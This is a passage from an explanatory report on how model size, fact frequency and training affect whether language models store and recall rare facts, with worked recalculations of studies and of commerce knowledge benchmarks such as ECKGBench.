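δ_F is the part of the common tasks that the network has not yet learned, and λ₁ is a constant that depends on those tasks. A wide network learns the common tasks almost completely, so δ_F is close to zero, further common examples hardly move the parameters, and the network keeps what it has learned about a rare task. In a narrow network, δ_F stays large, and the common examples keep pulling the parameters back. In the two-task example at width 2, the network can briefly learn the rare task's first feature, but the common task's second feature has higher utility and displaces it.

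One experiment showed this by withholding a rare task for a fixed number of steps (1,280 in one version), then supplying all the missing examples at once so that the total number stayed the same. Narrow networks learned something each time but lost nearly all of it before the examples appeared again. Wide networks kept much of what they learned and built on it. The networks had learned less of the rare task by the end when the waits were longer, and the drop was much steeper in narrow ones.

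### Rare tasks in models trained on real text

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with the OLMo design in five nominal sizes of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. All trained on the same public text, up to 210 billion tokens. The team inserted one of two artificial tasks into this text, both built from 100 randomly chosen tokens that each stood for a number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two such tokens precede a label for whether the first number is smaller than the second. In the addition task, the third token stands for the sum of the two numbers, with the hundreds dropped. Each task has 10,000 pairs, half of which the team kept for testing. A model can do well on the test pairs only if it has inferred which number each token stands for.

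The team varied the frequency of the inserted task from roughly a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the task at lower frequencies than smaller ones did. They also did better on held-out pairs, so they had not just memorised the training examples. On the addition task, only the larger models trained at the higher frequencies generalised in this way.

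To separate retention from frequency, the team inserted N examples every N batches, with N between 1 and 100. Every run contained the same number of examples, but the models did worse when the examples came in widely spaced groups. With 100 examples every 100 batches, larger models retained more between groups. This is the strongest evidence on language models because only the spacing changed, so the number of repetitions can't explain the difference.

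The gradient measurements are meant to show why. For the comparison task, the team identified the most important first-layer neurons and computed the direction in which the full set of task examples would move them. They compared this direction with the one in which ordinary text moved the same neurons, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged 0.10 (± 0.09) in the 20-million model and less than 0.0001 (± 0.02) in the 1-billion model. Ordinary text thus kept disturbing the task's neurons in the small model but barely affected them in the large one.

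A positive average means that ordinary text moved the small model's neurons slightly towards the task, which alone would help, so any damage must come from variation between batches. Huang and colleagues also interpret the small model's similarity as random collisions. The measurement covers one task and selected neurons in one layer, so it is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

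### What carries over from tasks to facts

The study tests rare tasks rather than single facts. Every example of the comparison task gives information about the same hidden ordering, so 5,000 different examples all help the model learn one rule. A museum's founding year follows no rule, so only further mentions of that year reinforce it. The rarest task also appeared once every ten batches, or about 5,000 times over a full run, while a long-tail fact may occur fewer than ten times. The model sizes and frequencies at which the tasks became learnable therefore don't transfer to facts, and neither does the shift from memorising examples to learning a general rule.

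Competition for parameters and forgetting between exposures should both carry over. Chang and colleagues observed the forgetting with invented passages, and it was slower in the larger model. Liu and colleagues' explanation is therefore partly right, since a large model does retain more of the material that is rare in its training data, although that material does not appear more often.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used facts to test competition for parameters. They mixed invented biographies, much like those Allen-Zhu and Li used, with ordinary web text. In one set of runs, they trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, of which 10 to 40 per cent were biographies of 320,000 people. Small models completed almost none of the facts. Above a critical size, accuracy rose quickly to more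 than 60 per cent, and the critical size was larger when biographies made up less of the text.

Small models failed to recall the biographies even with more repetition. The team trained a 70-million-parameter model on a mixture with 20 per cent biographies for sixteen times as long, until each person had appeared about 3,000 times, and accuracy stayed near zero. The model had room for the biographies but used its parameters for the web text instead. If each biography holds about 47 bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, all 320,000 need some 15 million bits, and at 2 bits per parameter the model could store 140 million.

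Gu and colleagues explain the result by asking what one more bit of storage is worth. A bit spent on a fact saves one bit of prediction error each time the fact comes up, so its value equals the fact's frequency. A bit spent on web text also reduces error, but by less and less as the model grows. If the error on web text falls with capacity M as M^(−α), the value of a further bit falls as M^(−(α+1)). A model that minimises its total error stores a fact only if the fact's frequency exceeds

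$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\,\alpha+1}}$$

For their web text, α was 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. They then made groups of invented people appear at different frequencies, found the lowest frequency at which models of each size reached 80 per cent accuracy, and measured an exponent of 1.152. At that rate, a model with ten times the parameters can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

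The team also tested for the pattern in Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, using PopQA questions and Wikipedia page views in place of frequency. Larger models in each family again handled less popular subjects. The relationship between model size and popularity roughly followed a power law, but its slope differed between families. This is weaker evidence than the biography runs because page views are a poor guide to how often the rarest subjects occur in training text.

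Because of this threshold, a small model can learn more from fewer facts, as Gu and colleagues found. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from a mixture containing biographies of 1.28 million people. When the researchers kept only half of the people but the same share of biographical text, each biography appeared twice as often and accuracy rose to 37 per cent. With 62.5 per cent of the people, accuracy was near zero. A developer who adds a complete product catalogue to a small model's training text may therefore teach it less than one who adds a well-chosen part. Shorter statements also help, because more of them fit into the same amount of text. When the team added bare lists of names, birth dates and occupations to real Wikipedia biographies, with the lists totalling 30 per cent of the biographies' length, their model learned about twenty times as many facts.

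### Trading model size against frequency

The S-shaped formula in *Predictable Confabulations* explains 60 per cent of the variation in how well models recalled scholarly references. It also shows how model size trades off against the number of publications on a topic. The curve is almost straight near its middle, so two slopes give the trade-off there. In the Llama family, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.22. Across all 16 models, a tenfold increase in publications raised it by about 0.08. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore has the same effect as nearly three tenfold increases in publications (0.22/0.08), so a model ten times larger would do as well on a topic with about 600 times fewer publications.

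The ratio is approximate because one slope comes from Llama models alone and the other from all four families. The coefficients of the full curve give 3.2 instead of 2.8, which changes the 600 to 1,600. The size slopes for Mistral and Gemma are close to Llama's, but Qwen's is 0.37, partly because its smallest model scored near zero. Models with the same number of parameters also differed in quality by up to 0.23, about the effect of a tenfold increase in size.

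The smallest models' answers show frequent material displacing rare facts. Asked for works on political science, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave nine references, eight of them to Robert Dahl's famous book *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters gave 236 references with only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. When the models could not recall a specific paper, they gave names and titles that occur often in text.

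The formula rests on the theory that a fact's signal must exceed the noise from other facts, and several steps in it are untested. The noise arises because the theory treats each fact as a direction in a space that has far fewer dimensions than there are facts, so the directions overlap. The theory also assumes that three quantities follow power laws:

- the strength of a fact's signal grows with its frequency in the training text,
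- the number of dimensions available for facts grows with the number of parameters, and
- the frequency of a single fact grows with the number of publications on its topic.

The researchers could not check any of the three separately. They chose the S-shaped curve because it suits a score between 0 and 1, not because the theory requires it. They had no access to any model's training text and did not vary frequency themselves, so the study shows that frequency and recall are associated, not that frequency causes recall.

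The third assumption matters most for rare facts, because extra publications mostly add new facts. If the signal grows in proportion to frequency and the number of dimensions in proportion to parameters, a ratio of three implies that a tenfold increase in publications makes each fact only about 1.5 times more frequent. The table compares the resulting rates with the one from the biography experiments.

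| Basis | What a tenfold step in parameters makes up for |
|---|---|
| Biographies mixed with web text (Gu and colleagues) | A fact that is about 14 times rarer |
| Theory with the simplest exponents (*Predictable Confabulations*) | A fact that is about 3 times rarer |
| Fitted results for references (*Predictable Confabulations*) | A topic with about 600 to 1,600 times fewer publications |

The first two rows estimate the same quantity but differ by a factor of more than four, which affects how much knowledge a larger model would gain. With the distribution of frequencies that the researchers measured in their database of scholarly topics, a model ten times larger would learn eight or nine times as many facts at the biography rate, and two and a half times as many at the theory's rate. The higher figure is closer to the results of the capacity experiments, where the number of stored facts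 grew in proportion to model size. However, Gu and colleagues obtained the biography rate with small models and uniform, artificial facts, and they expect such sharp thresholds to blur on real text, where some kinds of knowledge are harder to learn than others.

The theory behind *Predictable Confabulations* uses the word "interference" differently, to mean that other facts drown out the one the model is retrieving, even if training has damaged nothing. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, training on common material removes what the model had learned. Tests of finished models can't separate these two effects, because both leave rare facts unanswered and both weaken as models grow. Overwriting is the better-supported cause, because the experiments that followed models during training did observe the loss. But noise during retrieval may also contribute, in which case some of the facts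 a model fails to give are still in its parameters.

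## Stored facts that a model fails to recall

A model can get a closed-book question wrong because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to recall it. An accuracy score counts both as the same error, although the remedies differ. A larger model or more training text can supply a missing fact, while a stored one may need only a different question or further training in using stored facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart in 13 models. They call a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one it was trained on. The model recalls an encoded fact if it can also give it when asked in other words or from the other direction.

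### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues took the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out facts with a single answer that does not change over time and is hard to guess. The model wrote questions about each fact and used Google Search to discard any with more than one answer. After a manual check of doubtful cases, 2,150 facts remained, each with ten questions.

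One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the group Friends Again. Two tasks test whether a model has encoded it. In the first, the model continues the opening of the Wikipedia page, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. In the second, a question about the bassist replaces the unfinished sentence. Four closed-book questions then test recall without the page. Two are direct questions, which follow the order of the source text and ask for the bassist in different wordings. The other two are reverse questions, which name Paterson and ask for the band. The last four questions repeat the closed-book ones as multiple choice.

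Each model answered every question eight times, and it passed if more than half of the answers that were clearly right or wrong were right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of the two encoding tasks, but as known only if it passes all four closed-book questions. Calderon and colleagues asked the closed-book questions with and without reasoning, the intermediate text that many newer models write before they answer (the paper calls it thinking). They tested encoding without it, so that a model could not work out a fact it had not stored. Every fact then falls into one of five profiles:

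- encoding failure: the model has not encoded the fact and does not know it,
- recall failure: it has encoded the fact but does not know it, even with reasoning,
- direct recall: it has encoded the fact and knows it without reasoning,
- recall with reasoning: it has encoded the fact but knows it only with reasoning, and
- inference without encoding: it has not encoded the fact but reaches it by reasoning, perhaps through a good guess.

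The table shows the percentage of facts in each of the first four profiles for Google's Gemma 3 family and two of the strongest models in the study. The fifth profile never accounts for more than 1 per cent of facts in these models. The last column, calculated from the same results, is the percentage of encoded facts that the model recalled directly.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with reasoning | Direct recall | Encoded facts recalled directly |
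|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 85 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 57 | 29 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 35 | 33 | 7 | 24 | 37 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 23 | 32 | 9 | 36 | 47 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 12 | 22 | 62 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 11 | 15 | 72 | 74 |

Encoding failures fell from 85 per cent in the smallest Gemma model to 23 per cent in the largest. Recall failures made up 13 per cent of the smallest model's errors, 58 per cent of the largest one's and 87 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's. GPT-5 encoded 95 per cent of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98 per cent, but without reasoning they failed to recall 34 and 26 per cent of all facts, respectively, despite having encoded them.

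In the last column of the table, the share of encoded facts that the Gemma models recalled directly rises from 6 to 47 per cent as the models grow. This suggests that scale improves access to stored facts, whereas Calderon and colleagues conclude that it increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve what it can access. Recall failures became more common with scale mainly because the smallest model had encoded very few facts that it could fail to recall.

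The definitions also make recall failures look frequent, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. GPT-5 passed both direct questions on 83 per cent of its encoded facts, both reverse questions on 74 per cent, and all four on only 65 per cent. Asking only the direct questions would therefore reveal about half as many failures.

### Rare facts and popular facts

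Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, the fifth whose Wikipedia pages had the fewest views, with popular facts, the fifth whose pages had the most. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones.

Multiplying the encoding and recall rates gives the share of all facts that the model could state without reasoning, about 60 per cent for rare facts and 84 per cent for popular ones. If the model had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, its share for rare facts would have risen only to 63 per cent, so nearly all of the 24-point gap comes from recall. The recall gap was also much larger than the encoding gap in nine of the other models. The exceptions were the three smaller Gemma models, which had failed to encode many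 of the rare facts.

Calderon and colleagues attribute the gap to the conditions under which a model learns a fact. If a rare fact appears in only a few contexts, the model is less likely to recall it when a question resembles none of them. Whether a question was worded formally or conversationally made no significant difference in any of their 104 comparisons, but the surrounding text and the direction of the question did matter.

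### Why direction matters

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that recall of a stored fact can depend strongly on whether the question follows the order of the training text. They invented 30 facts about fictitious celebrities for each of two groups, wrote 30 versions of each fact, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The name always came first in one group, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", and the description came first in the other. They then asked the model to give the description from the name and the name from the description.

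| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The figures are for the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters. When the question reversed the training order, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. Smaller models did no better, and neither a larger set of facts nor the 30 wordings helped. A model can usually reverse a fact in its prompt, so the failure concerns what training stores.

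This happens because models learn to predict text from left to right. A sentence that runs from A to B trains a model to give B after A, but does not directly train it to give A after B, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains. A popular fact will usually appear in both orders in the training text, but a rare one may not. If each mention were equally likely to use either order, a fact with two mentions would appear in only one order half the time, and a fact with ten mentions about once in 500. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens because of Zipf's law.

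Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined other training methods that reduce the reversal curse and found that the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that a company fact and its reverse took up as much space as two unrelated facts.

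The effect is weaker for real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it those parents' names and asked for the child, it named the child 33 per cent of the time. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training text, and the team could not rule out that OpenAI had trained the model to withhold personal information. Llama models without such training showed the same imbalance.

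### Recognising an answer without producing it

In the multiple-choice version of Calderon and colleagues' test, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the link in both directions and only fail to recall it. A simpler explanation is that the options include the band's name, so a model can check each one in the direction it learned the fact, from Love and Money to Bobby Paterson, and pick the one that fits. A correct choice would then show only that the model has stored the fact in one direction.

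Recognition may also need less training than production. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease. Throughout training, they tested whether each model could name the cure and whether it could judge if a proposed cure was right. All the models could judge a fact before they could produce it. When the team then continued training on unrelated facts, production collapsed, while judgement declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models. Learning new facts may therefore leave a model unable to state a rare fact well before it has lost that fact entirely.

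Davidson and colleagues found the same order in finished models. GPT-5.4 gave the right final score for basketball games from around 2013 about half the time when asked for it, but it accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of false ones. Further training alone can also create a gap between recognising a fact and recalling it. According to *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), supervised fine-tuning, which trains a finished model on example answers, lowered a model's score on TriviaQA from 63.1 to 43.8, while its multiple-choice accuracy barely changed.

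A model can sometimes pick the right answer from a list without having stored the fact. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked three models who wrote each of 9,108 scientific papers. For papers with at most two citations, the error rate exceeded 98 per cent. But when GPT-4o had to choose the right authors from four lists, it scored 79 per cent on these papers after an adjustment for guessing. Zhong and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to failed retrieval. However, papers with so few citations hardly appeared in the two open training corpora they searched. The search misses titles with different capitals or punctuation, but a model is unlikely to have stored the author lists for many papers that its training text may never mention. It could instead have matched a paper's topic to names that often occur in that field. Accuracy dropped, but stayed well above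 chance, when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author.

A hint smaller than a list of options can also bring out an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them complete it. Among questions whose answers have at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy. The correct first token also narrows the possible answers, so a model may correct an error by guessing better rather than by recalling the fact. To check, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that suited the question and were equally probable under the model. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, so at least some of the answers were probably stored. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint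 corrected a similar share, 40 to 50 per cent, in every model except the three weakest.

### How reasoning brings facts out

Users cannot supply the first token of an answer they don't know, but they can let the model reason before answering. In Calderon and colleagues' study, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had encoded but not recalled directly, but only 5 to 20 per cent of those it had not encoded. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 21 points to 12.5. For GPT-5, it narrowed the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

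These gains come from models trained to reason. Prompting other models to think step by step helped less, recovering about a third of such facts for GPT-4.1 and a fifth for the largest Gemma model. The percentages count the facts that a model gains by reasoning but not those it loses.

Reasoning helps models answer questions such as who played bass in a band, which is surprising because there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in three models that can answer with reasoning on or off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 mostly simple factual questions and measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised this share for every model and nearly doubled it for one. With reasoning, the models could therefore give correct answers that 100 attempts without it had not produced.

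One cause is that each additional token gives the model another round of computation before it has to answer. The team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on questions built from templates. On SimpleQA Verified, filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

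The other cause is that recalling related facts helps the model reach the answer. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong man without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. Related facts helped on average, but the experiment doesn't show that they help equally with isolated facts. The model could find the tenth king partly by counting along a list, which it can't do for a museum's founding year.

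Related facts that a model invents can also mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts stated during reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 per cent of answers were right when all those facts were correct, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On the template questions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. Part of the gap arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the team compared different attempts at the same question. A model that remembers little about a subject has fewer true facts to start from, so the risk is probably greatest for the rarest subjects.

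More reasoning does not always help a model recall facts. Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models and found no meaningful change in how often the models produced the right share price, basketball score or lottery number. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports that greater effort mostly lengthened the text before a wrong answer. Both results come from varying the amount of reasoning, whereas Calderon and Gekhman and their colleagues compared reasoning with none. Some reasoning may be enough to bring out most of the facts a model can recall, and further effort cannot supply facts that were never stored in training.

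Developers can also train recall directly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models do not recall facts as well as they can by default, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, improves their recall. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), such training makes a model reliably give answers it previously gave only rarely, without adding knowledge. The training works only if the model occasionally gives the correct answer, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

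### Whether scale has done its work

Calderon and Yona (2026), summarizing *Empty shelves or lost keys?* for Google Research, write that the leading models "encode nearly all facts". The paper limits this claim to its benchmark, and that limit matters a great deal for rare facts.

Wikipedia is among the sources developers are most likely to include in training text, and Calderon and colleagues chose it partly so that even small models would have encoded some of the facts. Each question also had to pass a web search check, which favours facts that are documented elsewhere. The facts in the bottom fifth by page views therefore come from the least-read pages of a well-covered source. The study includes no facts that appear only once in a shop's catalogue or a local archive, which are much rarer.

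The encoding test may also overstate what models have stored. A model sees about 100 words of the page before it has to supply the answer, and a capable model may guess some answers from that context. Calderon and colleagues told the model that selected the facts to avoid guessable ones, and Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters passed for only 14 per cent of the facts, so a weak model can seldom guess the answer from the text. A strong model can infer more, and the study has no control for this, such as pages written after a model's training ended. Guessing would matter most for rare facts, which a model is least likely to have stored. It would make missing facts look like recall failures and so exaggerate the recall gap between rare and popular facts.

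Tests of more obscure facts give different results. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* tested five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on 791,060 long-tail facts in Arabic and English. In each language, 67 to 93 per cent of the facts were unknown to each model, and larger models in the same family still missed most of them. For any two models from different families, 75 to 91 per cent of the facts unknown to at least one were unknown to both, which is more than chance would produce. This overlap suggests that the facts were too rare in all the models' training text, although the models could also share difficulties in recall. *Beyond Questions* (2026), which measures omissions as well as errors, reports that no model covered more than 35 per cent of the knowledge tested. Within the Gemma family, coverage rose with every increase in size.

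Accuracy on Li's harder questions also still rises with model size. These findings are compatible with near-complete encoding of Wikipedia, since for the largest models, most Wikipedia facts may lie above Gu and colleagues' frequency threshold and rarer facts below it. Li's questions don't distinguish better encoding from better recall, and the Gemma results suggest that both improve with size. Li's comparison of release dates showed no clear gain for newer models, as it would have if failed recall were the main obstacle and newer training methods had largely overcome it.

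Nobody has yet published the full set of encoding and recall tests for a specialised field. Calderon and colleagues designed their procedure so that others could apply it to documents from a particular domain. They put the cost of testing one leading model on all 2,150 facts at about 500 dollars.

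## Commerce: what the benchmarks show

Several teams have built tests of commerce knowledge, and all found that larger models tend to score higher. None counted how often the tested facts occur in training text, so the scores can't show directly whether the gain comes from rare facts. How to interpret the scores depends on the kind of knowledge each test covers and on whether that knowledge could have been in the models' training data.

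### What commerce knowledge consists of

The table sorts commerce knowledge into six kinds, with examples from the tests discussed below. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has counted these facts in training text.

| Kind | Example | Presence in public text |
|---|---|---|
| Product functions | Rapid heating matters for a microwave oven | Common |
| Categories | A sunglasses case belongs under glasses storage boxes | Common as an idea, rare as one marketplace's exact label |
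| Colours and styles | Flame red resembles rhyme red | Mostly rare |
| Brands | Tiffany & Co. dates from 1837; Fastee mainly sells grills and other cookware | Common for famous brands, rare for most |
| Platform rules | Which faults make an advertising picture fail review | Partly public |
| Listings | A particular Louis Vuitton bag sold for 816 dollars | Mostly absent |

Listings are by far the largest kind. *WeMM-Ecom* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of coffee beans, which a shop may sell as one 500-gram bag or as a pack of two 250-gram bags. The total weight is the same, but the shop must treat them as separate variants, and general training text rarely records such details.

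*JD Oxygen AI Item Center (Oxygen AIIC) V1* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the catalogue of JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, and the system that processes its updates. The catalogue holds tens of billions of items. The system processes hundreds of millions of item updates a day and has produced hundreds of billions of pieces of product knowledge. Storing 100 billion of these at nine bits each would take 900 billion bits, or 450 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, with no room left for language. Many entries would soon be out of date. JD.com keeps its list of categories and attributes outside the model's parameters so that staff can change it without retraining.

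A larger model can't recall a fact that its training text never contained. It may still guess the answer or derive it from other facts, but neither works reliably for most selling prices and net weights. A developer can add the missing text to the training data or supply it with the question. The second option may not fully make up for the text's absence from training. In *NanoKnow*, models of every size that were given a passage to read still did better on questions whose answers also occurred in their pre-training text, though those questions may have been easier.

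### How Liu and colleagues built ECKGBench

Liu and colleagues built the shopping test ECKGBench from a knowledge graph, which is a database of entities joined by labelled relations. The entities are product categories, functions, styles, designs, colours and groups of shoppers on Taobao. A program combined them through 15 relations into 4.8 million candidate triples, each made of two entities and the relation between them. Annotators marked 2.1 million of the triples true and the rest false.

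The researchers made each question by hiding the last part of a true triple and turning the rest into a sentence with a blank. They had several language models draft a sentence pattern for each relation, then chose the best one and edited it where necessary.

The wrong options, or distractors, came from triples that annotators had marked false. For a question about which colour resembles flame red, the pool contained colours that annotators had rejected as a match. The team wanted distractors of medium difficulty. If the answer was "rhyme red", then "dawn red" and "dusky red" would be too hard to rule out, and "blue" and "green" would be too easy. An embedding model, which converts words into lists of numbers that can be compared for similarity, removed the options that were too hard or too easy. Four language models then picked three distractors from the rest.

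GPT-4 and a DeepSeek model next looked for questions whose answer did not fit. Human experts reviewed the questions that both models had rejected and restored the good ones. Human reviewers separately rated the quality of the finished questions at 0.92 out of 1, compared with 0.85 for a version with random distractors. GPT-4 rated the finished questions at 0.61.

GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Max helped to pick the distractors. The two highest scores on the test were 66.8 per cent for Qwen2-Max, which is related to Qwen2.5-Max, and 66.6 per cent for GPT-4. A model may find it easier to reject wrong answers that it or a close relative picked. This should have less effect on comparisons between two sizes of model in the same family.

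Liu and colleagues split the questions into common and abstract knowledge. Common knowledge covers what shoppers often ask, such as what a product does, whom it suits and in which season. Abstract knowledge covers links between concepts, such as one colour belonging to another or two styles being similar, which they consider rare in daily life.

Liu and colleagues presented their work in November 2025 at CIKM, a peer-reviewed conference. They attribute the larger models' better scores to memory of rare concepts, writing that a large model can "repeat them several times in its pre-training corpus and strictly remember them". Within one model family, slower forgetting is a likelier cause than repetition.

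### The size effect, recalculated

Each model answered every question twice, once without help (zero-shot) and once after seeing solved examples (few-shot), and its overall score is the average of the two. Three families in the test include both a small and a large model. For these, the gain per tenfold increase in size is the difference in score divided by the base-10 logarithm of the size ratio. Llama 3's score rose by 11.5 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters, which is 0.94 of a tenfold step, so the gain is about 12 points per step.

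Part of every score is luck, because a model that knows nothing still picks the right one of four options a quarter of the time. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest. Its score p is then

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{4} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k = \frac{4p-1}{3}$$

Llama 3's scores of 42.2 and 53.6 per cent become 22.9 and 38.2. The correction makes every gain a third larger.

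| Family | Parameters (billions) | Overall scores | Gain per tenfold step | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 and 70 | 42.2 and 53.6 | 12 (± 5) | 16 (± 7) |
| Yi 1.5 | 6 and 34 | 43.3 and 54.2 | 15 (± 6) | 19 (± 8) |
| Qwen2 | 7 and 72 | 56.9 and 64.9 | 8 (± 5) | 11 (± 6) |

The margins are 95 per cent intervals and depend on the number of questions, which Liu and colleagues do not state but which can be worked out from their percentages. Nearly all the scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 460 for common knowledge and 391 for abstract knowledge. The larger Yi model, for instance, got 249 of 460 and 207 of 391 right without examples. Together that is 456 of 851, or 53.58 per cent, which matches the average in the table of results.

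With 851 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, and the difference between two such scores has a margin of about 4.7. The true margin for the difference is probably smaller, because both models in a family answered the same questions. All three families therefore show a real gain from size, but the data aren't enough to establish that the gain is larger for Yi than for Qwen2.

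The correction for guessing is also incomplete. A model that can rule out two of the four options guesses right half the time, so the corrected scores still include some points gained by elimination. Some of the gains are larger than the 15.9 points Li measured and some are smaller, but Li's figure depends on a particular mix of questions, so the agreement means little.

Factors other than knowledge also affect these scores. Solved examples raised the smaller Llama 3 model from 34.8 to 49.6 per cent, a larger gain than the family's overall score got from a ninefold increase in parameters. A few examples are unlikely to teach a model hundreds of links between Chinese shopping concepts, so they probably helped it understand the task or answer in the expected form. The larger Llama 3 model led the smaller one by 17 points without examples but by only 6 with them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored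 41 per cent, well below the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2. The prompt asked for only the chosen option, but Gemini's zero-shot replies averaged 88 tokens, compared with 3 for Qwen2-Max.

### Common and abstract knowledge

If larger models did better because they remember rare concepts, we would expect them to gain most on abstract knowledge. The published zero-shot scores show the opposite in all three families. The table gives the difference between the small and the large model in percentage points, not the gain per tenfold increase in size.

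| Family | Common, zero-shot | Abstract, zero-shot | Common, few-shot | Abstract, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, as published | 25.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3, if two scores were swapped | 14.3 | 20.6 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Yi 1.5 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 18.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 11.3 |

The Llama 3 result probably contains a printing error. Liu and colleagues list the 70-billion-parameter model at 57.98 per cent on common knowledge and 46.94 on abstract knowledge, with an average of 52.02. Weighting the scores by the number of questions, 460 and 391, gives 52.9, but swapping them first gives 52.0, which matches the listed average. A swap also fits the other Llama 3 results, where the abstract score is always higher. If the scores were swapped, Llama 3 gained more on abstract knowledge, and the pattern holds for only two families.

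Even there the evidence is weak, because the gap between the two gains is 7 points for Yi and 5 for Qwen2, and the margin of error on such a gap is more than 9 points. With solved examples, only Yi still shows a clear advantage for common knowledge.

Abstract knowledge is also a poor proxy for rare knowledge, because a model can match pairs such as "cloud white" and "milk white" from the words alone. A small gain on a hard category doesn't rule out an effect of rarity either, since Li found the smallest gains on both the rarest and the easiest facts. ECKGBench therefore provides evidence that larger models do better on shopping questions, but no evidence that rare concepts are the reason.

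Liu and colleagues also tried to find out which questions lie beyond a model's knowledge. They asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, without fine-tuning, each question five times and varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. At a temperature of 0.2, the model was right all five times on 35 per cent of questions and at least once on 58 per cent. They interpret the gap as knowledge that was in the training text but that the model had not learned firmly. They suggest that the remaining 42 per cent was either absent from the training text or too hard for a model of that size.

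Guessing undermines this reading, because a model choosing at random among four options would be right at least once in five attempts on 76 per cent of questions. Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied without adding knowledge. When the team raised it from 0.01 to 0.5, the share of questions answered correctly at least once rose from 48 to 68 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 47 to 44 per cent.

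### Brands and industry terms in ChineseEcomQA

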